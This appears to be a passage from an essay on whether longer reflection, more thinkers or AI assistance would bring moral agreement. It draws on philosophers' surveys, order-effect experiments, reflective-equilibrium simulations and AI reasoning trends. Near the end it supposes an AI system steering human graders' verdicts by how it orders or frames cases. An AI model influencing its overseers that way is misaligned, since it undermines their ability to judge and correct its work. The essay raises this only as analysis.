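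It also matters who the extra thinkers are. Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, had language models repeatedly revise their own answers. On average, 54% of the runs got stuck within the first four rounds on a set of answers that they were unlikely to leave, and some of those sets contained no correct answer. Switching between different models during a run lowered the share of runs that got stuck by 21 percentage points, and the mixed runs found correct answers that the same number of independent attempts had missed. A philosophical tradition that keeps refining its own ideas could get stuck in the same way, and adding people from another tradition might help it get unstuck more than adding people from its own.

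Even with ideal thinkers, one slow step can limit the whole process. If extra thinkers could instantly finish two of the three 300-year steps in the earlier example but couldn't speed up the third, the average time would fall from 900 years to 300, and adding more thinkers couldn't reduce it further. The chance of an answer within the first century would rise from 0.5% to 28%. If Torges is right, in his essay for Forethought, that changing one's values takes at least a human lifetime, it would be such a step.

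## What has longer reflection achieved so far?

No civilization has tried a long reflection, so there is no record of how its benefits change with time. The closest substitute is academic philosophy, where a few thousand people think and argue about hard questions for a living. If more reflection reliably brings agreement, or makes judgments less sensitive to irrelevant details, philosophers should show some sign of it.

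### Eleven years of philosophers' opinions

The philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers ran the PhilPapers Survey in 2009 and repeated it in 2020. In the first survey, they put 30 questions to the members of 99 leading departments, mostly in the English-speaking world, and 931 (about 47%) answered. In the second, they surveyed a much wider group of 7,685 people, and 1,785 (23%) completed it.

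Results from the two surveys can differ because philosophers changed their minds or because departments hired new people and others retired. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers that hosts the results, therefore also compares the answers of people who took both surveys. The table gives their answers on metaethics (here, the dispute between moral realists and anti-realists) and normative ethics (what makes acts right or wrong).

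| View | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Metaethics: moral realism | 54.9% | 56.4% |
| Metaethics: moral anti-realism | 30.6% | 27.6% |
| Metaethics: other answers | 14.5% | 16.0% |
| Normative ethics: consequentialism | 29.4% | 23.7% |
| Normative ethics: deontology | 22.8% | 20.8% |
| Normative ethics: virtue ethics | 16.0% | 18.7% |
| Normative ethics: other answers | 31.8% | 36.8% |

Consequentialists judge acts by their outcomes. Deontologists hold that duties or rights can forbid an act even when it would have the best outcome, and virtue ethicists start from what a person of good character would do.

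The percentages are consistent with a group of 337 people, in which case realism gained a net five people. If realism kept gaining 1.5 percentage points every eleven years, it would pass 80% in about 170 years, but a change of five people is far too small to support that forecast.

Opinion moved more in normative ethics, but it didn't converge. Consequentialism, the most popular of the three theories in 2009, had lost almost six points by 2020, and the three were closer together. Some of that loss may come from the 2020 questionnaire, which made it easier to accept several views at once (an answer counted here as "other"). The preferred measure on PhilPeople, called swing, cancels out changes that affect every answer equally. By that measure, these philosophers moved 2.2 points towards realism, 4.4 towards virtue ethics and 4.0 away from consequentialism. Most swings across the whole survey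 were under two points.

These are net figures, so the table would look the same if 40 people had become realists and 35 had stopped being realists. Philosophers may therefore change their minds more often than the totals show, but they mostly aren't changing them in the same direction.

Philosophers agree more about some practical questions than about ethical theory. In the 2020 survey, 78% said that abortion in the first trimester is permissible in ordinary circumstances and 72% said that capital punishment is impermissible, while no theory of normative ethics had more than 37% support. People who disagree about why acts are wrong can evidently agree that certain acts are wrong, which is encouraging for a civilization that mainly wants to avoid terrible mistakes. But the survey doesn't show whether philosophers reached these views by reflecting or just share the politics of other people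 with their education. They were more divided on eating animals, with 48% accepting eating meat, 26% favoring vegetarianism and 18% favoring veganism.

Veganism was also the answer most strongly associated with being young. Some changes in a profession's views come from new members rather than from anyone changing their mind, and a study that follows the same people for eleven years would miss those changes.

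### Two centuries of big questions

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers (2014) says that philosophy obviously makes progress. But his central claim is that there has not been "large collective convergence to the truth" on its big questions, such as whether there is a god, how mind and body are related, and what the fundamental principles of morality are. By "large" he means as much convergence as in mathematics and the natural sciences over the same period.

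Chalmers uses the 2009 survey as part of his evidence. On 23 of its 30 questions, the leading view had less than 60% support. But disagreement today doesn't show how much there was before, and nobody surveyed philosophers in 1809 or 1909, so he also compares two lists of problems. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert posed 23 problems for his field, and by 2014 mathematicians had clearly solved around ten and partly solved seven more. Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* appeared in 1912, and philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of its problems.

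Chalmers also makes a rough guess that perhaps 10–20% more philosophers in 2009 than in 1809 had true beliefs about the big questions of 1809, if whatever convergence there has been was towards the truth. If he means percentage points, that is five to ten points per century. This is one of very few estimates of the rate of progress, and he doesn't derive it from data. It also covers all of philosophy, and his clearest example of convergence is towards atheism, so progress in ethics could have been faster or slower.

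Chalmers attributes the slow pace to the fact that philosophers can usually reject a premise without giving up much. A mathematician who denies an axiom, or a physicist who denies a well-replicated observation, loses the argument, but a utilitarian who faces a counterexample can accept the strange conclusion or adjust the theory. Arguments therefore tend to produce what Chalmers calls "sophisticated disagreement", in which better versions of a view replace crude ones.

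Philosophers are good at ruling out particular claims, which is still progress. For example, they agree that knowledge is more than justified true belief, because someone can read the right time off a stopped clock without knowing what time it is. If moral reflection works the same way, a few centuries of it might rule out many of the worst options without identifying the best. Anyone counting only final answers would easily miss that progress.

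How much another century would add depends partly on why the big questions have stayed open. Chalmers considers seven explanations and thinks that each may be partly right, but that they don't fully explain the lack of convergence even together. Three of them have quite different implications for waiting:

- Successful parts of philosophy leave it. Physics, psychology, logic and economics all became separate fields once people had better methods for their questions. The questions that remain would then give too gloomy a picture of what reflection achieves. Chalmers accepts part of this, but points out that psychology has not done much to settle the mind–body problem that came before it.
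- Some areas may have no objective truth to attract opinion. More time would then have to improve people's values by some standard other than truth.
- Human minds may be badly suited to philosophical questions. Colin McGinn and Peter van Inwagen both think that people are not intelligent enough to answer the big ones. If so, extra centuries of unaided human thought would add little.

Chalmers regards the last possibility as open. He also suggests that major progress may become possible only once philosophical sophistication passes a certain point, which people are still working towards. On that view, the returns curve would start slowly, like the curve for a question with several steps that must come in order. Two centuries of modest progress are consistent with this view, but about equally consistent with a permanently flat curve.

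Daniel Stoljar is more optimistic. In *Philosophical Progress* (2017), he argues that philosophers have solved many of their past problems but overlook this because new problems keep arising under the old headings. For example, the mind–body problem that Descartes faced is not quite the one philosophers discuss now. Chalmers had already allowed that some questions drop off the list because people settle them, and he gives the question of whether all people are equal as a possible moral example, but he thinks this happens less often than in the sciences. He also notes that philosophers' agreement on equality reflects agreement in society more generally, so it is hard to say how much credit philosophy deserves.

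*Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) observes that professional philosophy has increased its output over the long term and embraced a scientific model of inquiry, but hasn't converged on the big questions. This is some evidence against expecting agreement to grow in proportion to the total time spent thinking. It is weaker evidence about the effect of calendar time, because most of the growth in output is recent.

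### Does stopping to think make judgments more reliable?

Philosophers may disagree because most or all of them are bad at judging these questions, which would be worse than slow progress. *Epistemic progress despite systematic disagreement* distinguishes this view, pessimism about reliability, from pessimism about progress. Experimenters can test reliability without knowing the right answers by checking whether a judgment changes when they change only an irrelevant detail.

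The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman reported in 2012 that the order in which professional philosophers read moral puzzles affected their judgments at least as much as other people's. In a larger experiment, reported in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they tried to eliminate the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

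Each participant judged two versions of the trolley problem, in random order. In the Switch case, someone saves five people from a runaway boxcar by diverting it onto a sidetrack, where it kills one. In the other case, someone saves the five by pushing a hiker into the boxcar's path or by opening a trapdoor beneath one person. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral. Across all participants, reading the other case first raised the average rating of Switch from 3.2, slightly good, to 4.2, slightly bad.

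Specialists were no less affected by the order of the cases. Among philosophy professors who specialized in ethics, 26% gave the two cases the same rating when Switch came first, and 56% when it came second. The shift among the other philosophers was smaller, from 42% to 52%, though the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

Participants also chose between two responses to a disaster. In one version, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. One program saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one in four chance of saving everyone and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Among philosophers, 79% took the gamble when the options described how many people would "die", compared with 32% when equivalent options described how many would "be saved". The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%.

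To test the effect of reflection, Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to think about arguments on both sides, and about how they might respond if someone described the case differently. These participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering, and took about twice as long as the others (a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case, compared with 49). The extra thought changed some verdicts, since 39% of these participants rated the two trolley cases equally, compared with 54% of the others. But the order and wording of the cases affected their answers as much as they affected the others'.

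An extra 49 seconds is weak evidence about the effects of centuries of reflection. The findings about expertise are more troubling, because the specialists had already spent years on these subjects. Even those who said they had expertise on the trolley problem itself, or had held a stable opinion about it before the experiment, showed effects as large as anyone's. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, later work has confirmed the findings.

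This order effect may be unusually strong for trolley cases, however. The 2020 PhilPapers Survey found it again among philosophers who would not push a man off a footbridge to save five people. Of those who answered the footbridge question first, 67% would divert the trolley, compared with 84% of those who answered it second. But Bourget and Chalmers also checked 9,900 ordered pairs of questions for order effects, using a significance threshold that one pair would be expected to pass by chance. Only two pairs passed, one of which was the trolley pair, so most philosophical opinions don't seem to depend this heavily on question order.

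Opinions about general principles may also be more stable than verdicts about cases. In the 2012 study, the order of the cases appeared to affect whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, the principle that killing someone as a means is worse than killing them as a side effect: 62% accepted it with one order and 46% with the other. In 2015 the figures were 59% and 62%, a difference that could easily be chance. Philosophers' opinions of another principle, about harming people face to face, still shifted with the cases they had seen.

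A large community has an advantage over a single person because many of these errors should cancel out when its members compare their judgments, if they met the same cases in different orders. The errors won't cancel if everyone learns the cases in the same order or in the same loaded words, and more time for reflection wouldn't help unless somebody noticed this.

### Reflecting alone and reflecting together

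The philosopher Hilary Kornblith argues in *On Reflection* (2012) that reflection in general is less reliable than philosophers have assumed. He holds that a way of forming beliefs is valuable only if it tends to lead to the truth, and he cites psychological findings to argue that reflection often doesn't.

Ambardekar (2024), in *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection*, replies to two arguments from this critique. One is that people can't reliably check their beliefs unless they know why they hold them, and they are often wrong about why. A juror may believe that the evidence persuaded her when the defendant's manner did. The other is that reflection has to change people's minds for the better, and it doesn't reliably do so.

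Ambardekar rejects the first argument because people can reflect without examining their own motives. The juror can ask whether the evidence supports a guilty verdict without knowing what originally persuaded her. He accepts that reflection must improve people's beliefs, but argues that Kornblith's evidence is about people thinking alone. In a discussion, someone who disagrees can demand reasons and raise objections that a person might never have raised against herself. Ambardekar argues that Kornblith hasn't shown social reflection to be unreliable and that there is some initial reason for optimism, though he doesn't claim to have proved that it is reliable.

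The reply seems right, and it matters because a long reflection would be collective. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants answered alone, so their studies largely left social reflection untested. But philosophers already reflect together, in seminars, journals and referee reports, and they have failed to converge. Discussion might make each person's views better thought out without bringing people closer to agreement.

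### Simulated reflection

Philosophers can use computer models to ask whether people would agree if they all followed a good method perfectly. The usual candidate is reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls named. A person starts with judgments about particular cases, looks for principles that account for them, and then adjusts both until they fit together.

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned this into a formal model, and Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, used it to study agreement. Each simulated agent holds a set of commitments C, which began as C₀, and a theory T. The agent gives its position a score:

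Z = 0.55 × A(C, T) + 0.35 × S(T) + 0.10 × F(C, C₀)

A measures how well the theory accounts for the commitments. S is higher when the theory's few principles imply a lot, and F is higher when the commitments stay close to the initial ones. The agent picks the best theory for its current commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and repeats this until nothing changes.

Freivogel gives the example of an agent that starts with three judgments: a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, a bystander may divert a trolley from five people to one, and a bystander must not push a man off a bridge to save five. The agent then considers the principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone. This principle fits two of the judgments but contradicts the one about diverting the trolley. The agent accepts the principle and reverses that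 judgment.

For the main study, Freivogel generated 13,000 random sets of arguments, each linking seven sentences, and gave two agents different starting commitments in each. He looked at agents that reached a full equilibrium, meaning that no available position scored higher and the theory accounted for exactly the agent's commitments. In 2,444 pairs, each agent reached exactly one such equilibrium. The two agents reached the same equilibrium in 648 of these pairs, or 27%.

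Agreement rose by a looser standard, under which Freivogel counted two positions as compatible if someone could accept both without contradiction. With agents that could reach several equilibria included, 7% of the pairs were compatible at the start and 31% at the end. The method also made 17% of the initially compatible pairs incompatible.

He also ran agents from every possible starting position in 30 sets of arguments. In a typical set, 870 starting positions led to only 22 different equilibria. This large reduction counts against the charge that reflective equilibrium can justify anything. Yet no question was settled for everyone, because for every sentence in all 30 sets, some equilibrium included the sentence and another included its denial.

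An agent that has reached equilibrium in this model stops, so another thousand years of solitary thought would add nothing. It could start again only if it received new arguments or learned of other agents' conclusions, and the model includes neither. If real reflection is at all like this, the benefit of extra time depends on new cases, arguments and critics.

*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) models ten agents who consider cases one at a time. Each agent's rule consists of a central example and a limit on how much other cases may differ from it. When an intuition conflicts with the rule, the agent can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the example or change the limit. Agents who began with the same rule could end up with different ones because they resolved early conflicts differently. All the agents sometimes agreed, but only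 when they shared many other things, such as their intuitions and ways of handling conflicts.

The model probably makes agreement look harder than it is, because its agents never reconsider a case once they have accepted or rejected it. Baumgaertner and Lassiter chose this rule so that every agent would reach an equilibrium, but it also makes early accidents permanent. A civilization that reflected for centuries could reopen old cases, which is one of the better reasons to take so long. The agents also don't influence one another, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter conclude that interaction probably helps the communities that do reach a shared equilibrium.

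Neither model can show whether the agents' conclusions are true. The sentences in Freivogel's model have no content, and agents who share a mistake could agree on it perfectly.

### Is ethics too young to judge?

At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that belief in God had prevented moral reasoning from developing freely. He wrote that very few people before recent times had made non-religious ethics their life's work, and that many people had studied it systematically only since about 1960. He thought it was too early to predict whether people would eventually agree about ethics as they do about mathematics, so it was not irrational to have high hopes.

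If Parfit's date is right, the subject is about 66 years old. Even a century without an answer would be unsurprising on any of the illustrative returns curves, so the lack of agreement so far is weak evidence about which curve ethics might follow.

Parfit's date is open to dispute. Religious thinkers argued carefully about war, lying, property and punishment for many centuries, and much of that reasoning doesn't depend on their theology. If it counts, ethics has had far longer to converge, and its record looks worse. Even if ethics is young, its youth explains only why it might not have converged yet and doesn't show that it ever will.

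The surveys cover very little thought compared with a long reflection. If all 7,685 philosophers in the 2020 target group had worked full time for the eleven years between the surveys, they would have done about 85,000 years of thinking. MacAskill's 10 billion people reflecting for 10,000 years would do more than a billion times as much. Also, only some of the philosophers were working on ethics.

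Philosophers also had different incentives from a civilization that had to decide what to do with a galaxy. One explanation Chalmers considers is that philosophy may reward disagreement more than the sciences do. An academic can build a career on defending a neglected position but has little to publish when they agree with a colleague's argument. A civilization making such a decision would have more reason to look for common ground, though it might also feel more pressure to agree too soon.

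The results from philosophy are therefore weak evidence about what a whole civilization would achieve in a millennium. They are strongest as evidence against the idea that a few more decades of ordinary academic work would bring agreement on the foundations of ethics. Chalmers wishes he had surveys from 1809 and 1909 to compare with the recent ones. A civilization beginning a long reflection could ask the same questions every decade from the start, and after a few centuries it could estimate far better what another century would be likely to add.

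## How far can AI shorten the time needed?

Philosophy may have moved slowly partly because so few people have worked on it. If so, AI could bring rapid progress, because it can supply far more thinking than people can. The usual argument starts with technology. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade, and others have extended their argument to moral reflection.

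### From more research to faster progress

According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, human research effort grows by about 4% a year. When they published in March 2025, the computing power available for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and models of a given ability were becoming about ten times more efficient to run each year. Together, these trends could multiply the number of AI systems that can be run by 25 each year.

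This growth adds little to the world's research while AI does only a small part of it. It starts to dominate at parity, when AI systems together contribute as much as the world's roughly ten million human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably reach parity within two decades. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort then grows fivefold a year, which makes it about ten million times larger after a decade. That scenario assumes that companies can no longer enlarge their training runs and that AI doesn't set off a cycle of ever faster self-improvement.

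Progress grows more slowly than research effort, because researchers use up the easy discoveries and people working at the same time often duplicate each other's efforts. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that making a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over that decade. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold because experiments take time and equipment is scarce. Even in the conservative scenario, research effort easily grows by more than that.

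The same calculations show that returns to effort diminish steeply. If we ignore delays from experiments, the conservative scenario yields a little over 300 years of progress in a decade. Effort grows more than 16,000 times as much as a century of progress requires, but this produces only about three times as much progress.

The main reason for extending the argument to ethics is that philosophers rarely have to wait for physical experiments, as the pseudonymous philosophy writer Bentham's Bulldog notes in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026). MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the greatest acceleration in fields that advance through pure reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science. Bentham's Bulldog also wrote *For A Deep Reflection*, which extends the argument to moral reflection too, so the two essays are not independent support.

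Even the 100 trillion years in MacAskill's best-known description look manageable if we count only thinking time. Suppose AI research effort starts level with that of ten million human researchers, grows fivefold a year, and all goes into moral reflection. It would add up to 100 trillion years of thinking in just over a decade, or in five to six years if it grew 25-fold a year. If only 1% of the effort went into moral reflection, reaching that total would take about three years longer in the slower case and about a year and a half longer in the faster one, provided the growth continued.

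But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the speed of human brains and the schedules of institutions to hold back good decisions, and they think learning by trial and error over human lifetimes will be too slow. Their list of the last century's achievements includes decolonization, feminism and animal rights alongside penicillin and quantum theory. Those moral changes depended on millions of people living and voting differently as well as on research, and a model that calculates progress from research effort leaves this out.

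### The part that stays slow

Suppose a civilization needs 1,000 years of reflection at human speed, and AI can do a share p of it s times faster. If the fast and slow parts happen one after another, the calendar time is:

T = 1,000 × ((1 − p) + p/s)

The work that AI can't speed up limits how much time it can save, a principle computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If AI does its share 1,000 times faster, a reflection that would otherwise take 1,000 years takes about 500 years when AI can speed up half of it, 101 years when it can speed up 90%, and 11 years when it can speed up 99%.

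| Share AI can speed up | Years if AI is 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 550 | 500 | 500 |
| 90% | 190 | 101 | 100 |
| 99% | 109 | 11 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 101 | 2 | 1 |

Once AI is 1,000 times faster than people, making it another 1,000 times faster saves less than a year in every row. Raising the share of the reflection that AI can speed up from 90% to 99% saves 90 years. The whole reflection can end within months, as some recent proposals suggest, only if everything AI can't speed up also fits into those months.

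MacAskill and Moorhouse answer this kind of objection by arguing that overall progress depends on the average across fields, so a standstill in particle physics wouldn't prevent a century's worth of progress elsewhere. This is right for technology, because better computers are valuable whatever happens in physics, and for moral questions that are independent of each other. But it doesn't work for a decision that depends on every step in a chain. For example, a civilization that must decide how much weight to give insects can't make up for a missing theory of consciousness with extra progress in logic.

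Their stronger answer is that if experiments are the bottleneck, abundant thinkers can spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the most useful ones and analyzing the results, so experimentation may take less time. A civilization that wanted to know how a new institution affects the people who grow up under it might need three well-chosen trials, run side by side, instead of a long series of poorly designed ones, though each trial would still last as long as a childhood.

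The time AI saves also depends on whether the slow part grows with the total. If the slow part is always 10% of the work and AI is 1,000 times faster than people, 1,000 years of reflection would take 101 years and 10,000 years would take 1,009. If the slow part is instead a fixed 60 years, they would take 61 and 70 years. The gap between a millennium and ten millennia, which is most of what the early proposals disagreed about, would then shrink to nine years.

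To estimate how much time AI could save, we need to know which parts of moral reflection are like the work it has already sped up, as well as how fast it thinks.

### Mathematics, where a computer can check the answer

In 1996 a computer program solved a mathematical problem that had been open for 63 years. Herbert Robbins had asked in 1933 whether three simple equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". The logician Alfred Tarski worked on the problem without solving it. The theorem-proving program EQP found a proof that the equations are enough, as its developer, William McCune, reported in *Solution of the Robbins Problem* (1997).

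We can't tell how many years EQP saved, because nobody knows when people would have found the proof. But the case shows that 63 years without an answer is not a good reason to expect another 63 in a subject that relies on pure thought.

Computers can check proofs as well as find them. If mathematicians write a proof in the programming language Lean, a computer can check every step. One reader of *For A Deep Reflection* objected that any step of reasoning might be wrong, so people who reason for longer without testing their ideas against the world are more likely to end up seriously mistaken. For example, if each step has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-step argument has a 37% chance of being sound, and a 1,000-step argument has a chance of about 1 in 23,000. A proof checker catches the bad steps, so mathematicians can trust very long arguments that no person has read closely.

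Nothing similar checks a long moral argument. Faster thinking makes this problem worse. AI could produce in an afternoon an argument that would have taken a philosophical tradition centuries to develop, and during those centuries critics would have attacked every step. A civilization could partly protect itself by accepting only conclusions that several separate arguments supported, but it would still need to judge each argument.

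### Does thinking for longer keep helping?

Language models have usually gained less from each additional unit of thinking. Ord points out that the performance of OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, launched in 2024, rose roughly logarithmically with the amount of computing it used to think. The curve for a question of unknown difficulty has the same shape.

Early reasoning models also seem to have stopped improving once they had thought for about as long as they ever did in training, as James Tillman argues in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter (November 2026). He calls the ability to keep improving past that point "compute extrapolation".

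He illustrates it with an experiment from *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025), which trained small models on maths problems with thinking limited to about 24,000 tokens (short pieces of text). One model wrote out its reasoning without a break. Another worked in chunks, and after each chunk the program deleted everything except the last few thousand tokens, so the model had to carry forward whatever it needed. On problems from a 2025 competition, the first model leveled off at about 30% correct, while the second reached about 35% with 128,000 tokens and was still improving.

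Tillman thinks the leading companies achieved something like this around the end of 2025, at least in some fields. He calls the evidence circumstantial because the companies don't publish how long their models think in training. One piece of evidence is Ord's comparison of AI with people, which uses data from the UK's AI Security Institute and has large error bars. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 needed about 370 times as many tokens to gain as much as a person gains by thinking ten times longer. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, needed about 46 times as many.

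These ratios suggest that counting tokens or years of machine thought overstates how much AI reflection achieves. If the ratio of 46 held at every scale, matching a person who thought 1,000 times longer would take about 97,000 times as many tokens. But the figure fell eightfold from one model to the next, and newer models may well do much better.

Adding more AI systems won't necessarily shorten the time either. Tillman expects companies to divide long tasks among many agents, because buying more hardware is easier than making one agent think faster. He mentions a swarm of about 10,000 OpenAI agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. But he reports that OpenAI researcher Noam Brown attributes little of the swarm's effectiveness to its size.

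For moral reflection, the most important part of Tillman's essay is his view of where longer thinking helps. He expects the gains to have the highest ceilings in fields where incremental progress is easy to recognize, such as mathematics and computer hacking. A system can build on its latest partial proof if it recognizes that the proof is better than the previous one, but otherwise it may think for a year and get no closer to the answer. Tillman expects the benefits to spread to other fields as AI gets better at noticing small differences in quality, so the limit may not be permanent.

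### Does moral philosophy have a signal like this?

In *Three types of automated alignment work* (Forethought, November 2026), Cotton-Barratt separates running experiments on AI systems from the conceptual work of working out what people should want those systems to be like. He thinks the conceptual work is harder to automate because it lacks a "verifiable signal about what constitutes progress". He is writing about AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend, but moral philosophy has the same difficulty.

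Moral claims may be even harder to test than claims in other subjects that lack easy tests. Joe Carlsmith makes this comparison in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026). Nobody can check a forecast for 2050 today, but people can grade the same forecaster on predictions for next month or on questions from the past. Carlsmith argues that ethics never provides such feedback. People can observe that opinions are changing or a consensus is forming, but they still have to ask whether the consensus is right.

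Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, expects sufficiently advanced AI to know how people would extend their moral ideas to new cases. He worries more about whether AI systems will actually reason that way. He suspects that different alien species would converge on similar science, but that part of human ethical reasoning may be peculiar to humans. If so, AI could think very quickly in a way that people would never endorse, and more of that thinking wouldn't bring people closer to their idealized values.

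Bentham's Bulldog draws the opposite conclusion. If moral truth consists of what people would value under certain conditions, AI should find it more easily, because what people would value is a fact that someone could in principle verify. This seems right once people have chosen the conditions. But if Torges is correct that no procedure for reflecting has special authority, people would still have to choose among procedures, even if AI accurately reported the result of each. Verifying a report might also require someone to go through the procedure.

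A recent example from population ethics shows that AI can speed up the formal parts of moral philosophy. In a February 2026 interview with Wiblin, MacAskill discussed the saturation view, a theory he is developing. On this view, diversity has value in itself, so each further copy of the same kind of life adds less value than the one before. The theory avoids some notorious problems, including the "repugnant conclusion" that a huge population of people with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population with excellent lives. MacAskill credits ChatGPT Pro with an enormous boost to the formal work, because it let him work out mathematics beyond his training.

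The theory also has the unwelcome implication that extra suffering of a kind that already exists can matter only up to a limit, however many beings it affects. AI can help prove that the theory implies this, and a computer can check the proof, as in mathematics. But deciding whether to accept the implication or reject the theory relies on judgment, which cannot be checked in the same way.

Much moral reflection resembles the first job. Philosophers draw out what principles imply, look for contradictions, find counterexamples and identify factual mistakes that arguments depend on. If AI did all of this very quickly, a civilization might rule out many bad views within a few years. It would still face the disputes that remain after both sides understand every implication, which are the ones professional philosophers have failed to agree on.

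### Dai's pessimism, seven years later

Dai expected AI to run into this difficulty. *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* lists four routes to a good future besides a long reflection after AI arrives. People could solve the important problems themselves and program in the answers, or work out how philosophical reasoning works and program in the method. Alternatively, AI could learn philosophy from humans or simulations of them, or it could stay obedient to its users, in which case enough of them would need to care about getting philosophy right. Dai thought it would be hard to complete any of these without something going wrong.

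In the discussion below the essay, Dai gave reasons why AI might speed up technology more than philosophy. People understand philosophical reasoning much less well than mathematical reasoning, and working out how it works is itself a philosophical problem, so AI that is weak at philosophy won't help much. The most obvious way to use machine learning for philosophy also seemed risky to Dai. And companies can sell technical ability more easily than wisdom.

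One commenter suggested that the gap might narrow instead, because humans are "just barely" capable of philosophy, which other animals can't do at all, and this may leave AI more room to improve on them. The commenter called these intuitions extremely fragile and probably wrong, but I think they are somewhat plausible. People's verdicts on trolley cases can depend on which case they read first, and AI could be more consistent than that without reasoning perfectly about ethics.

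So far, events since then fit Dai's prediction better. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that by early 2025 AI was already outscoring PhD-level experts on difficult science questions. Bentham's Bulldog rates AI's answers to philosophical questions in 2026 as better than most undergraduates' but worse than PhD students'. That rating is one writer's impression, and models are improving quickly. It also illustrates the problem, because nobody can verify it by running the philosophical answers through a proof checker such as Lean. Dai was still discussing the possible gap with Moorhouse in June 2026, in Forethought's interview *Could AI help solve philosophy*.

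Another commenter asked Dai how well humanity has to solve these problems, which matters more for the length of a reflection. The commenter suggested that a pretty good future might need only modest philosophical progress, even if the best possible future needs answers that take millennia. Dai agreed there was a significant chance of this but thought it unwise to rely on it. If the commenter is right, AI could shorten the reflection by speeding up that modest progress and by showing sooner that the harder questions can wait.

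### Could people build a signal?

Bentham's Bulldog gives about 60% odds that the world could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions, but doesn't estimate when. One reason is that people already seem to know things they can't verify, such as that distant stars still exist after they pass out of view. AI might be able to copy whatever lets people know such things.

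People can often recognize better philosophy than they can write, and one proposal in the essay relies on this. Human philosophers would grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, and developers would use the grades to train systems that reason slightly better than the graders. Those systems would then grade the next generation, and so on. The grades would reward skill rather than agreement with the grader's views.

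This might produce excellent philosophers without producing agreement. Bentham's Bulldog admits that the ideal Kantian may be no better or worse at philosophy than the ideal utilitarian. Chalmers's account of "sophisticated disagreement" suggests that outcome is fairly likely, since better arguments among human philosophers have tended to improve rival views rather than eliminate them. The process could then reach the top of the ladder quickly and still leave the civilization with a more refined version of the same dispute.

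The graders' own errors are another danger. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues describe "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear standards of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. They argue that AI research on such tasks will contain systematic errors that nobody detects, even if the AI systems aren't trying to deceive anyone. They are writing about AI safety, but their definition fits ethics well. They also count some research management as fuzzy tasks, such as deciding which lines of work to pursue and whether the work as a whole is broad enough. A fast reflection would require such decisions constantly.

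Human approval becomes an even weaker check if AI can influence it. Carlsmith imagines a system that can predict how people's answers to a question will change with the way it presents the question. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments suggest that this is realistic even with expert judges. Changing the order of two trolley cases roughly doubled the share of ethics specialists who rated them the same. A persuasive AI system could therefore get a particular verdict without lying, and even a well-meaning one could influence people because it would have to present the cases in some order.

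Carl Shulman, a researcher on advanced AI, has suggested a different method, which Bentham's Bulldog considers perhaps the most promising. Developers would train several very capable systems with different approaches to reasoning. One might give more weight to intuitions about cases, and another to simple principles. The developers would test them on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as forecasting and physics, and then ask the most successful ones about ethics.

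This would probably eliminate approaches that are bad at reasoning in general. But two systems could be equally good at physics and forecasting and still disagree about whether equality matters in itself. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that success in ethics may depend on starting with the right intuitions. Agreement among the systems would be some evidence that they were right, but weaker evidence if they had all learned from the same human writing. For example, ten systems trained only on the books of a slave-owning society might all agree that slavery is acceptable.

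Cotton-Barratt mentions an idea that could help with that worry, which is to train a language model only on old texts and look for ways to make it rediscover later theoretical work. Researchers could do the same in ethics by testing which methods of reflection lead a model trained on writing from before 1700 to reject slavery or accept votes for women. A method that succeeded on many such cases would have something like a track record. The test depends on present opinion being right about those cases, which is reasonable to assume for slavery, but a method would get no credit for finding errors that people still make. The test is therefore more useful for ruling out bad methods than for confirming that a method is good.

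### When checking becomes the slow part

Checking can become the slow part of research even in the sciences, although a comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests that people have a better record of judging research in fields such as biology and physics than in philosophy. If AI saves a scientist seven hours in a 40-hour week, she can do about 1.2 times as much of the same work. If that work is thinking of hypotheses, and she can't test them any faster, her backlog of untested hypotheses will grow. On a larger scale, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect extra AI thinking to become steadily less useful unless laboratories and equipment grow too.

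Mathematics has a related problem, because a computer program such as Lean can confirm that a proof is correct but can't make anyone understand it.

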